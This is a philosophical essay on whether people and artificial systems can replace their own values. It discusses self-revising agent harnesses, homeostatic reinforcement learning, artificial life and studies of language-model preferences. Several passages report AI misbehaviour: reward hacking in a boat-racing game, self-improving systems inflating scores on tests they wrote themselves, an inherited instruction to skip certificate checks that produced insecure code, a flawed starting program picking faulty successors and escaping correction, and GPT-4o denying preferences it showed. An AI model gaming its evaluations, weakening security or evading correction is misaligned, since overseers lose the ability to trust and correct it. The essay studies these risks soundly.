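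His final values derive step by step from his first ones, but he never endorsed them on the basis of those. To that extent, revising values one at a time does escape the dilemma. But the outcome still depends heavily on which value he examined first. If he had started with the church, his commitment to thrift and family might have turned him against it, and he would have become a different man. If he started with thrift only because he happened to hear a sermon, the result was partly luck.

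### Aspiring to a value one only half grasps

Callard thinks people also change in a more purposeful way, which she calls *aspiration*. For example, a student who wants to love classical music pinches herself to stay awake at concerts, and arranges to go with a friend so that she won't go to the cinema instead. She has some sense of what other people hear in the music, knows that she is missing most of it, and relies on her teacher to tell her whether she is making progress.

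According to Callard, such a student's reason for trying to appreciate music is the value of music itself, which she can't yet fully see, so her reasons don't derive from her old values. They aren't arbitrary either, because she is working towards something. In Callard's account, the later self, who loves music, sets the standard by which the student's present efforts succeed or fail. Other accounts of self-change assume the reverse, that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one, as someone who makes a promise binds her future self. Callard's account doesn't require the future to influence the past, because the student's present desires cause her to practise.

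Callard describes something that plainly happens, but it is awkward to judge the student's efforts by the standard of her later self. If she gives up after a year, that self never exists, and it is hard to see what her efforts fell short of. A cult recruit is a worse problem, because he too begins with an inkling, relies on his teachers, and ends up approving of the whole process. The pear standard wins 12 points to 1 when judged by itself, and a cult can do as well when judged by its own standard, so something other than self-approval must make music worth the effort and the cult not.

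Callard considers the suggestion that music guides the student directly, without her future self. She replies that pinching oneself counts as a response to the value of music only because of the appreciation it leads to. That may be right about pinching, but it doesn't help anyone choose between going to concerts and joining a cult.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, accepts that aspiration is real but finds her aspirants oddly joyless, because they respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. Most people who come to love music liked some of it from the start. If the student enjoyed one slow movement and her taste spread from there, her new value grew out of an old pleasure, though no argument leads from one to the other. This case seems more ordinary, and it suggests that much of how people change is neither "derived" nor "arbitrary". It doesn't settle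 whether the student had good reason to let the liking grow.

### Choosing an experience that will change one's preferences

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies changes that people can't approach by degrees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes her example of the durian, a fruit that people are said to love or despise. People can't know from others' reports what it tastes like or whether they will like it. Some experiences also change the person who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which can change someone's core preferences and goals.

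Paul argues that standard decision theory can't handle such choices because a person can't assign values to the outcomes in advance. Chan (2016), in *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle*, reports the usual reply that decision theory was built to handle uncertainty. The reply works for the durian. If a traveller thinks she has an even chance of loving it, worth 4 to her, or hating it, worth −2, tasting it has an expected value of 1 and she should take a bite.

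It works less well for deciding whether to have a child. Suppose a woman ranks free evenings above bedtime stories, and knows for certain that as a mother she would rank them the other way round. She still has to decide which ranking to use, and more information won't help because she already knows both. She is in the same position as the agent with the apples and pears.

Paul suggests that a person can choose for the sake of *revelation*, that is, to find out what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that someone who chose on this basis alone would ignore moral reasons and her sense of who she is. Choosing for revelation also puts one part of the decision on each horn of the dilemma. She authorises the change out of curiosity, which she already has, but she doesn't choose the values she ends up with, which are whatever the experience happens to produce.

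### Acting before one has a goal

James March, an American theorist of organisations, thought people were too attached to having goals before they choose. NYU Stern's summary of his essay, *The Technology of Foolishness*, lists three articles of faith he questioned: that purposes exist before choices, that people should be consistent, and that they should calculate the effects of what they do. *Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005) repeats his point that a rational choice involves a guess about future consequences and another about future preferences. Better forecasts improve only the guess about consequences.

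March recommended some play, in which people stop demanding a reason for everything they do and treat their goals as hypotheses. Someone might join a pottery class for no particular reason and find months later that she cares a great deal about glazes.

She joined the class arbitrarily, but the dilemma returns when we ask why she stayed. If she stayed because pottery relaxed her, she sampled at random and kept what suited a standard she already had, much as the homeostat did. If she stayed because she had come to care about glazes, the play had changed her standard without her having a reason to change it. March could accept either answer. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) presents his career as a case for combining rational procedure with "sensible foolishness", because goals are unstable and inconsistent. His advice may well lead people to better goals, but he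 needs a later standard to judge them better.

### Learning norms when no feedback is final

The AI researcher Abram Demski wants a learner that could correct any of its standards, including those it uses to correct the others. In *Learning Normativity*, he bases this idea on the way children learn a language. Correct English isn't simply what people say or what they judge to be correct, because they make mistakes in both, and no grammar book covers every case. Children still learn it, and some come to write better than their teachers.

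Demski draws two requirements from this. First, the learner shouldn't treat any piece of feedback as certain, and should be able to reinterpret it later. It might discover that its teacher gives worse feedback just before lunch, or that when people call something "weird" they sometimes mean "bad". Second, every level of the learner should be open to correction. If engineers can't write down the right values, they can have the machine learn them, but then they have to specify what counts as learning them correctly. They can have it learn that too, but the same problem recurs at the next level, and so on. Demski proposes to replace this endless series with a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is a useful starting point at nearly every level.

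Demski's first attempt uses a *quantilizer*, a program designed to allow for errors in its own scoring. It takes plans from a source that is nearly always safe, ranks them by score, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. If one plan in a thousand from that source is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in a hundred. Demski has quantilizers choose the scoring, the source of plans and the size of the top group for other quantilizers, and looks for an arrangement that stays the same when the process runs again.

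Many arrangements stay the same, though, and some are terrible, just as an empty dish satisfies the equations for closure. Which arrangement the process reaches depends on where it starts. Demski concedes that a bad program at the start could choose harmless-looking successors with hidden faults and then drop out of the process, after which it couldn't be corrected. He also concedes that the step that converts people's feedback into changes never changes itself, so his design doesn't meet his own requirements. In a later post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, he adds that people can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of levels, so learning at one level has to inform the others.

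Even a design that worked would start from inherited assumptions, and two learners with different assumptions could learn different norms from the same teacher, just as Yudkowsky's two minds draw different conclusions from the same coloured balls. But the evidence would also shape what they learned, so their norms would be neither arbitrary nor fixed by the starting assumptions alone. This answers the dilemma well for something like grammar, where speakers already follow norms that a learner can get right or wrong. Whether it works for values in general depends on whether there is something comparable for the learner to get right or wrong.

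### Artificial learners whose evaluators change with them

Several research groups now let the criteria that guide an artificial learner change as it improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RuHarness, for agents based on language models. RuHarness revises the *harness*, the surrounding software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, without changing the model itself. It also keeps a *rubric*, a list of criteria for good behaviour. An unchanging rubric becomes less informative as an agent stops making its most common mistakes.

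In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks and the system turns the agent's recurring mistakes into new criteria. A judge that doesn't know which attempts succeeded marks whether each attempt met each criterion. Criteria rank higher if they separate successes from failures or detect failures that other criteria miss, and the top ten guide up to three proposed changes to the harness. The system adopts the best proposal only if it raises the agent's score on a separate set of tasks by more than a fixed threshold.

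Chen and colleagues then tested the agents on tasks that had played no part in any of this. The figures are average percentages of tasks solved:

| Language model | Original harness | Best rival method | RuHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.5 | 32.7 | 38.0 |

RuHarness had the highest average score with both models, by 4.5 and 5.3 points. Some of the margins probably amount to only a few tasks. For example, the software-engineering scores are all consistent with a set of 36 tasks. If the set was that size, RuHarness beat its nearest rival there by two tasks with the Qwen model.

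Although the rubric kept changing, the same definition of success always determined which criteria ranked high and which versions of the harness survived. So RuHarness revised its lower standards under a higher one that its designers held fixed, which is why we can say that it improved. Koch makes a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself but keeps the selection criteria its designers gave it.

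Without a fixed reference, a rising score is much weaker evidence of improvement. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when a system also revises its evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what it measures. Suppose its score rises from 60 to 90 on a test it wrote for itself but falls from 80 to 70 on the original test. Whether it has improved depends on which test we trust. The survey also cites work by Song and colleagues in which the scores used to accept or reject changes rose while externally measured correctness fell.

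Inherited instructions can also outlast the feedback that produced them. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites both an agent and its own method of improving it. Some of the training tasks involved websites with untrustworthy security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. They did so even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks, perhaps because nothing in those tasks penalised it. An early mistake can evidently persist in later versions even when no standard favours it.

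### What would show a genuine replacement

Koch suggests looking at what carries over to new tasks. A dog that has only learned about one bell will learn about a light at the usual speed, but a dog whose learning rate has increased will learn faster. A change of criterion should affect which later changes a system keeps. If we offered the agent a series of new habits that each gained it pears but lost it apples, an agent that still valued apples would drop the habits, and one that had come to value pears would keep them.

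As with the banker's longing for the sea, we would also have to rule out an older standard behind the change. Suppose the agent's rule moves weight towards whichever fruit gives it more energy. Its switch to pears is then a new means to an old end, and we could test this by giving it pears with no energy and seeing whether the weights move back. If the rule instead moves weight towards whichever fruit the agent ate last, changing the energy content will make no difference. This second rule ranks nothing, so it isn't a standard, even if somebody folds it into a larger description of the agent and says that nothing fundamental has changed, as Ashby did with his machines. The agent would have inherited a mechanism but lost the standard that came with it, which fits the weak inheritance claim but not the strong one.

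Showing that the system replaced its standard *reflexively* requires more evidence. Koch proposes measuring separately what a system represents about itself, what it can change, and whether the representation contributes to the change. A person's own account isn't enough, because people sometimes explain choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for having picked it.

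Some of the better human candidates for a system that replaces its own standard come from psychotherapy. Some anxious patients believe that worrying protects them, and a patient who believes this might refuse relaxation exercises because they make her worry less. She uses the belief as a criterion for judging other changes, so giving it up would count as an evaluative change in Koch's scheme. But she presumably valued worry because she wanted to be safe, and she still wants to be safe after the therapy. Koch concludes that nobody has yet established a case, human or artificial, in which a system represented its ultimate criterion and revised it under its own control.

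Even a clear case would leave open whether the system was the same one before and after the change. A patient who changes her values keeps her body and most of her memories, but a program that writes a successor with a different criterion and then deletes itself may keep neither. The program has replaced its own standard only if the successor counts as the same program.

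## Whether an artificial system could have a standard of its own

A gull starts with standards that it inherited, but few people would say that its hunger belongs to its ancestors. A program that can replace its criterion also starts with one that it didn't choose, because somebody wrote it. People often conclude from this that a machine's standard can never be its own, but to treat the program differently from the gull, they need to identify a relevant difference between them.

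### Whether it evaluates itself, and by whose criteria

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a learning system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success arise from the system or from outside it. Their answers for four kinds of system are:

| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do its criteria come from? |
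|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No | Labels that people gave the examples |
| Planning | Only by checking whether it has met the goal | A goal stated in advance |
| Control | Yes, from moment to moment | A target or cost function |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, over whole courses of action | A reward function |

A program trained by supervised learning might sort photographs into cats and dogs after seeing thousands that people had labelled. It labels each new photograph but can't check whether the label is right. A control system such as a thermostat continuously measures how far the room's temperature is from the target. A reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, can also take account of an action's later consequences. It can learn that giving up a queen in chess is a good move when it wins the game ten moves later.

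Rafiee and Sutton give the same answers for large language models as for supervised learning. They say these models learn to imitate human writing and can't judge their own output without an outside signal. This seems too strong for current models. They often find mistakes in their own drafts, and developers also train them by reinforcement learning, although the developers still choose what to reward.

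Some researchers have tried to make the criteria less dependent on the designer. In work on *intrinsic motivation*, for example, a robot receives a reward whenever it gets better at predicting its surroundings. It might play with a ball until it can predict the bounces and then move on to something else. The designer still chose to reward learning, even though the robot was never told to play with balls. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress towards autonomy but do not think any system has fully achieved it.

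The same question is hard to ask about an animal. A rat inherits its liking for sugar from its ancestors, so in one sense that criterion doesn't arise from the rat either. Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto treats reward as coming from outside the agent even when the agent's own body produces it, because the agent can't change it at will. Rafiee and Sutton consider an agent's criteria its own if they arise from its need to maintain its own organisation. They think a rat meets this condition and no artificial system yet does.

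### The robot with nothing at stake

Froese and Ziemke argue for this condition in detail in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). They discuss a robot with two inputs that its designer labelled "hunger" and "thirst". The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying the robot wants to drink is only a metaphor. In their view, adding a "value system" of this kind only complicates the connection between sensors and motors.

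They also consider a robot that moves around on a table without stopping or falling off the edge. Suppose we add a rule that it must stay on the left half of the table. Crossing to the right breaks the rule, but this makes no difference to the robot and matters only to the person who made the rule.

Froese and Ziemke take their explanation from Jonas, who pointed out that a target-seeking torpedo, unlike an organism, exists whether it is running or at rest. They conclude that current robots, which continue to exist whatever they do, have "nothing to be concerned about".

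The contrast between organisms and machines is less sharp than this suggests. A tardigrade, a tiny animal that lives in moss, can dry out, stop nearly all its activity for years and revive in water, and it remains a tardigrade throughout. Some machines can also destroy themselves through their own actions, as a drone does when it flies into a cliff. Still, a tardigrade has to rebuild and repair itself for most of its life, which a drone never has to do. Froese and Ziemke admit that their claim about concern doesn't follow by strict logic from facts about metabolism, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is.

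If Froese and Ziemke are right, a machine with its own standard can't be designed directly. They also reject artificial evolution as a method, because an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to select among, and a designer has to specify those individuals first. Engineers would instead have to design an environment in which an agent forms itself. Froese and Ziemke call this the "hard problem" of their approach.

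### Whether software can make itself

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms can set their own goals, beginning with staying alive, because they manufacture themselves. People supply an algorithm's instructions, data and objectives, so he thinks it always acts on somebody's behalf. He argues that more parameters or training data would not change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised.

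Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. Researchers have built self-reproducing patterns on grids of simple cells, and systems of symbols whose operations rewrite the program's own rules. But he doesn't think such a simulation would be alive, partly because computers separate software from hardware. Software doesn't build the processor that runs it, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes only work once they have folded correctly in conditions that the whole cell maintains.

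This is a real difference between a cell and a computer, but it shows less about machines than Jaeger wants. An algorithm in the abstract can't make anything, and neither can a gene sequence printed in a book. The fair comparison is between an organism and a whole working machine. No present machine manufactures and repairs itself as a cell does, but that doesn't show that people could never build one that did.

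Other critics disagree about whether a machine's material matters. *From Maps to Metabolism* holds that a system must maintain itself, whatever it is made of. A creature made of biological parts that only followed a program would be no better off than a "tin-can robot". Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, think the material matters too. A hammer can be made of steel or wood, but they argue that what an organism does is inseparable from the proteins, DNA and membranes it consists of. They give no test that would show whether a different chemistry could do the same work, so their conclusion about all machines goes further than their evidence.

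### Stipulated and constitutive conditions

In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Page (2026) agrees that a machine needs something at stake but doesn't require the machine to make its own parts. The paper proposes six computations that any adaptive system must perform. One of them, *valence*, evaluates things as good or bad for the system's own persistence. Most current machines instead get their evaluations from engineers, human ratings and task objectives.

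Page distinguishes conditions that somebody has *stipulated* for a system from *constitutive* conditions, which the system must maintain to keep working. A thermostat's setting is stipulated, because the thermostat works equally well at 5 degrees and at 20. A rat's body temperature is constitutive, because a rat that tried to keep itself at 50 degrees would die.

Page suggests that the lack of valence may explain *reward hacking*, in which a program earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, a program learning a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Page grants that such failures also have ordinary engineering explanations. Animal behavior also counts against the suggestion. Rats undoubtedly have something at stake, yet they will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't feed them.

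### Reward as a return to a set point

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built a model in which reward depends on the state of an agent's body. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), they describe the body by a set of quantities hᵢ, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point hᵢ*. The agent's *drive* measures how far the quantities are from their set points:

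D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m control how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose there is one quantity, with n = 4 and m = 2, so that the drive is the square of the distance. A meal that raises the quantity by 2 then has these rewards:

| Level before the meal | Reward if the set point is 10 | Reward if the set point is 4 |
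|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | −4 |
| 8 | 4 | −20 |
| 10 | −4 | −28 |

A set point of 10 makes a meal more rewarding to a hungry agent than to a nearly full one and makes overeating a punishment, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each case.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent which maximises this reward keeps its body stable, provided that it values later rewards less than earlier ones. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is less than 1, the total reward is

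D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low. If γ were 1, the drives in between would cancel out, leaving only the first and last. An agent that starved for a year and ate well on the final day would then earn the same total as one that was never hungry.

The model explains why the same food is worth different amounts at different times, but not where the set point comes from. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the set point, which makes it stipulated in Page's terms. If she changes it from 10 to 4, the agent will pursue 4 just as successfully, and nothing in the simulation will break. A real rat can't change its set points so freely, although its immune system raises its temperature set point during a fever.

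A robot that regulated only its battery charge would be an intermediate case. If its set point were zero, it would drain its battery and stop, so some set points would be better than others at keeping it running. But a recharge would restore everything it had lost, just as the metal balls re-form their branches when the current returns. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine should mean looking after its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

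Page cites two lines of research as signs that engineers can build evaluation into a system from the inside. Lewis and Cañamero made robots whose behaviour depended on internal needs, and Salge and colleagues studied *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent can affect what it will sense next. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions. In the open, its four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it where it is, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will leave the corner, even though no one programmed it to avoid corners. A robot that could climb walls would rank the same places differently. The ranking therefore depends on the agent's body, but the rule that more empowerment is better comes from the programmer.

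*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses the proposal that stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving could ground an artificial agent's values and norms. This is a middle way between grounding them in a metabolism and grounding them in a programmed goal. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot with self-reinforcing habits is a simple example. Such a robot needn't make its own parts; it only has to keep the habit going. But it is hard to see why a lapse in the habit would matter to the robot, when crossing to the right half of the table doesn't.

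### Programs that nobody scored

Artificial-life researchers have come closer to what Froese and Ziemke ask for by designing environments without any measure of fitness. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a computer memory in which programs copied themselves and competed for space and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Its descendants included parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Ray did not design the parasites, but he did write an ancestor that could already reproduce.

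In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without a self-copying ancestor, filling a memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, so an average program started with two or three instructions. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite any part of itself, and separated them again. In about 40 per cent of runs, the memory's contents changed abruptly within 16,000 rounds as programs that copied themselves over their partners appeared and spread. This could happen without random mutation, through the programs' changes to one another alone. But when the researchers tried a different programming language, in which the shortest known self-copying program was much longer, no self-copying programs appeared.

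These programs support the weak inheritance claim, since they came from random bytes and a fixed set of instructions, neither of which ranked anything. On the selected-effects account, their copying instructions have a function, because copying explains why those instructions spread. It is less clear whether the programs maintain themselves. Another program eventually replaces each one, so a program's pattern lasts only if it keeps making copies. But the computer supplies the energy and carries out every instruction, much as Spiegelman supplied the enzyme that copied his strands of RNA.

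Each program copies itself over whatever is next to it without ranking outcomes or choosing between them, so it has no preferences. The experiment shows that something with a function can arise in a computer without anyone specifying what it should do, but a preference would require a good deal more.

### Preferences in language models

Language models present the reverse case, because they make choices but do little to maintain themselves. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

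P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, cyclic preferences fell below 1 per cent, and the ranking of lotteries roughly followed their expected utility. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, although it would often deny such a preference if asked directly.

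Later tests suggest that part of this pattern comes from the way the researchers asked their questions. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' apparent values often changed with small changes in format. When they let a model say it was indifferent between lives in different countries, much of the ranking disappeared. A forced choice can make a slight tendency to pick one answer look like a firm preference.

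In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what models said with what they did. They asked Claude models which topics they preferred, then let the models move around a virtual environment where different places offered different topics, with rewards and penalties for some choices. What the models said and did agreed to a notable degree, more so in some models than in others. This agreement is better evidence of a preference than a questionnaire alone, since it involves a ranking that guides behaviour. But when the models rated their own well-being, rewording the prompt changed their ratings even if the meaning stayed the same.

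Even perfect coherence would not reveal where a system's preferences came from. A programmer could assign a random number to each of the 500 outcomes and write a program that always chose the outcome with the higher number. Its preferences would never form a cycle, even though they came entirely from random numbers. Mazeika and colleagues' result is interesting because nobody wrote such a list for GPT-4o. They also found that larger models tended to have more similar preferences, and suggested that overlapping training data might be the reason. If so, much of the models' ranking came from what people had written, though not from any one person's decision.

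### Treating machines and animals alike

A standard can come from "outside" in at least four senses, and a language model and a gull compare as follows:

| Possible source | Language model | Gull |
|---|---|---|
| A designer or user | Developers choose the training, and users give instructions | None |
| Ancestors | Human writing, and often the output of earlier models | Earlier gulls |
| Present surroundings | The conversation so far | Where it has recently found worms |
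| An observer's description | A researcher's fitted utilities | A birdwatcher's account of what it wants |

The clearest difference between artificial systems and animals is that artificial systems have designers, but a designer's involvement isn't enough to show that a preference isn't the system's own. Breeders selected border collies for their tendency to herd because they wanted dogs that would herd sheep. Yet when a collie circles a group of children in a park, it seems to be the dog that wants to herd them.

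Soto and Sonnenschein have a different reason for excluding machines. They say organisms are historical, because every organism comes from an earlier one, whereas a flame can start afresh. But if organisms also come from something earlier, it is odd to exclude a machine on the grounds that its standard did. They also ask whether an AI or its creator would decide if the AI had succeeded. We could ask the same about the collie and its breeder, and we would probably say that each has a standard.

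Critics could answer that breeders only altered an animal that already had a standard, because it was already keeping itself alive. This is a better reason to exclude machines, but it means self-maintenance supplies the basic standard and selection only adjusts it. People who accept this can consistently deny that training gives a machine a standard of its own, as long as they don't also say that evolution alone would give an animal one.

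Selected-effects theorists have less reason to exclude training as a source of functions. A training program keeps changes to a network's connections that improve the network's score, so the past effects of those connections help explain why they are there. Training usually adjusts a single network rather than selecting among many that reproduce, so a theorist who requires reproduction can exclude it. But Millikan and Garson both allow some kinds of learning to create functions within one animal's life. If they are right, it's hard to see why training couldn't do the same for a machine.

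The resulting standard might not be the one its designers intended. If people reward a model for answers they find convincing, training keeps the connections that made answers convincing, whether or not the answers were true. The model's history may then fit more than one account of what its behaviour is for, as does the history of the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things.

Dennett's account and those based on agency also allow that a machine could have a standard of its own. On the agency-based accounts, though, the machine would need more than predictable behaviour, such as an ability to question its own impulses.

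### What would change people's minds

Page proposes a test for whether a machine evaluates things for itself. The machine's evaluations should depend on its internal state and not just on its training, work in situations unlike its training, and help it persist. The first requirement needs care, because an amoeba's tendency to avoid poisons came from selection. If inherited evaluations can count as an amoeba's own, trained ones should be able to count for a machine that meets the other requirements.

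A robot that had to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts would be a stronger test of the view that self-maintenance is what matters. Its engineers could leave out any signal labelled "hunger" and then change its body so that it needed a new material. If it came to seek that material, as the rats short of sodium approached the salt lever, it would be much harder to call its needs a metaphor. Froese and Ziemke could still ask for more, since they claim only that their conditions are necessary. But if such robots kept failing wherever their designers hadn't foreseen the need, the doubts of the robots' critics would look better founded.

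Researchers first need to know whether a language model has a stable preference to explain. There would be little reason to credit a model with a standard if its choices changed whenever someone reworded the question, or vanished as soon as acting on them had a small disadvantage. Stronger evidence would be a model that pursued the same outcome across languages and tasks, and found another way to reach it when the usual way was blocked.

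Researchers could then look for the source of a model's preferences by training several copies on the same text from different random starting points. If all the copies had the same preferences, and those preferences changed when the text changed, the models would have inherited them from the text. If each copy had different but stable preferences, the differences would have come from chance rather than from the developers or the text. Ashby's homeostat similarly took its settings from a table of random numbers.
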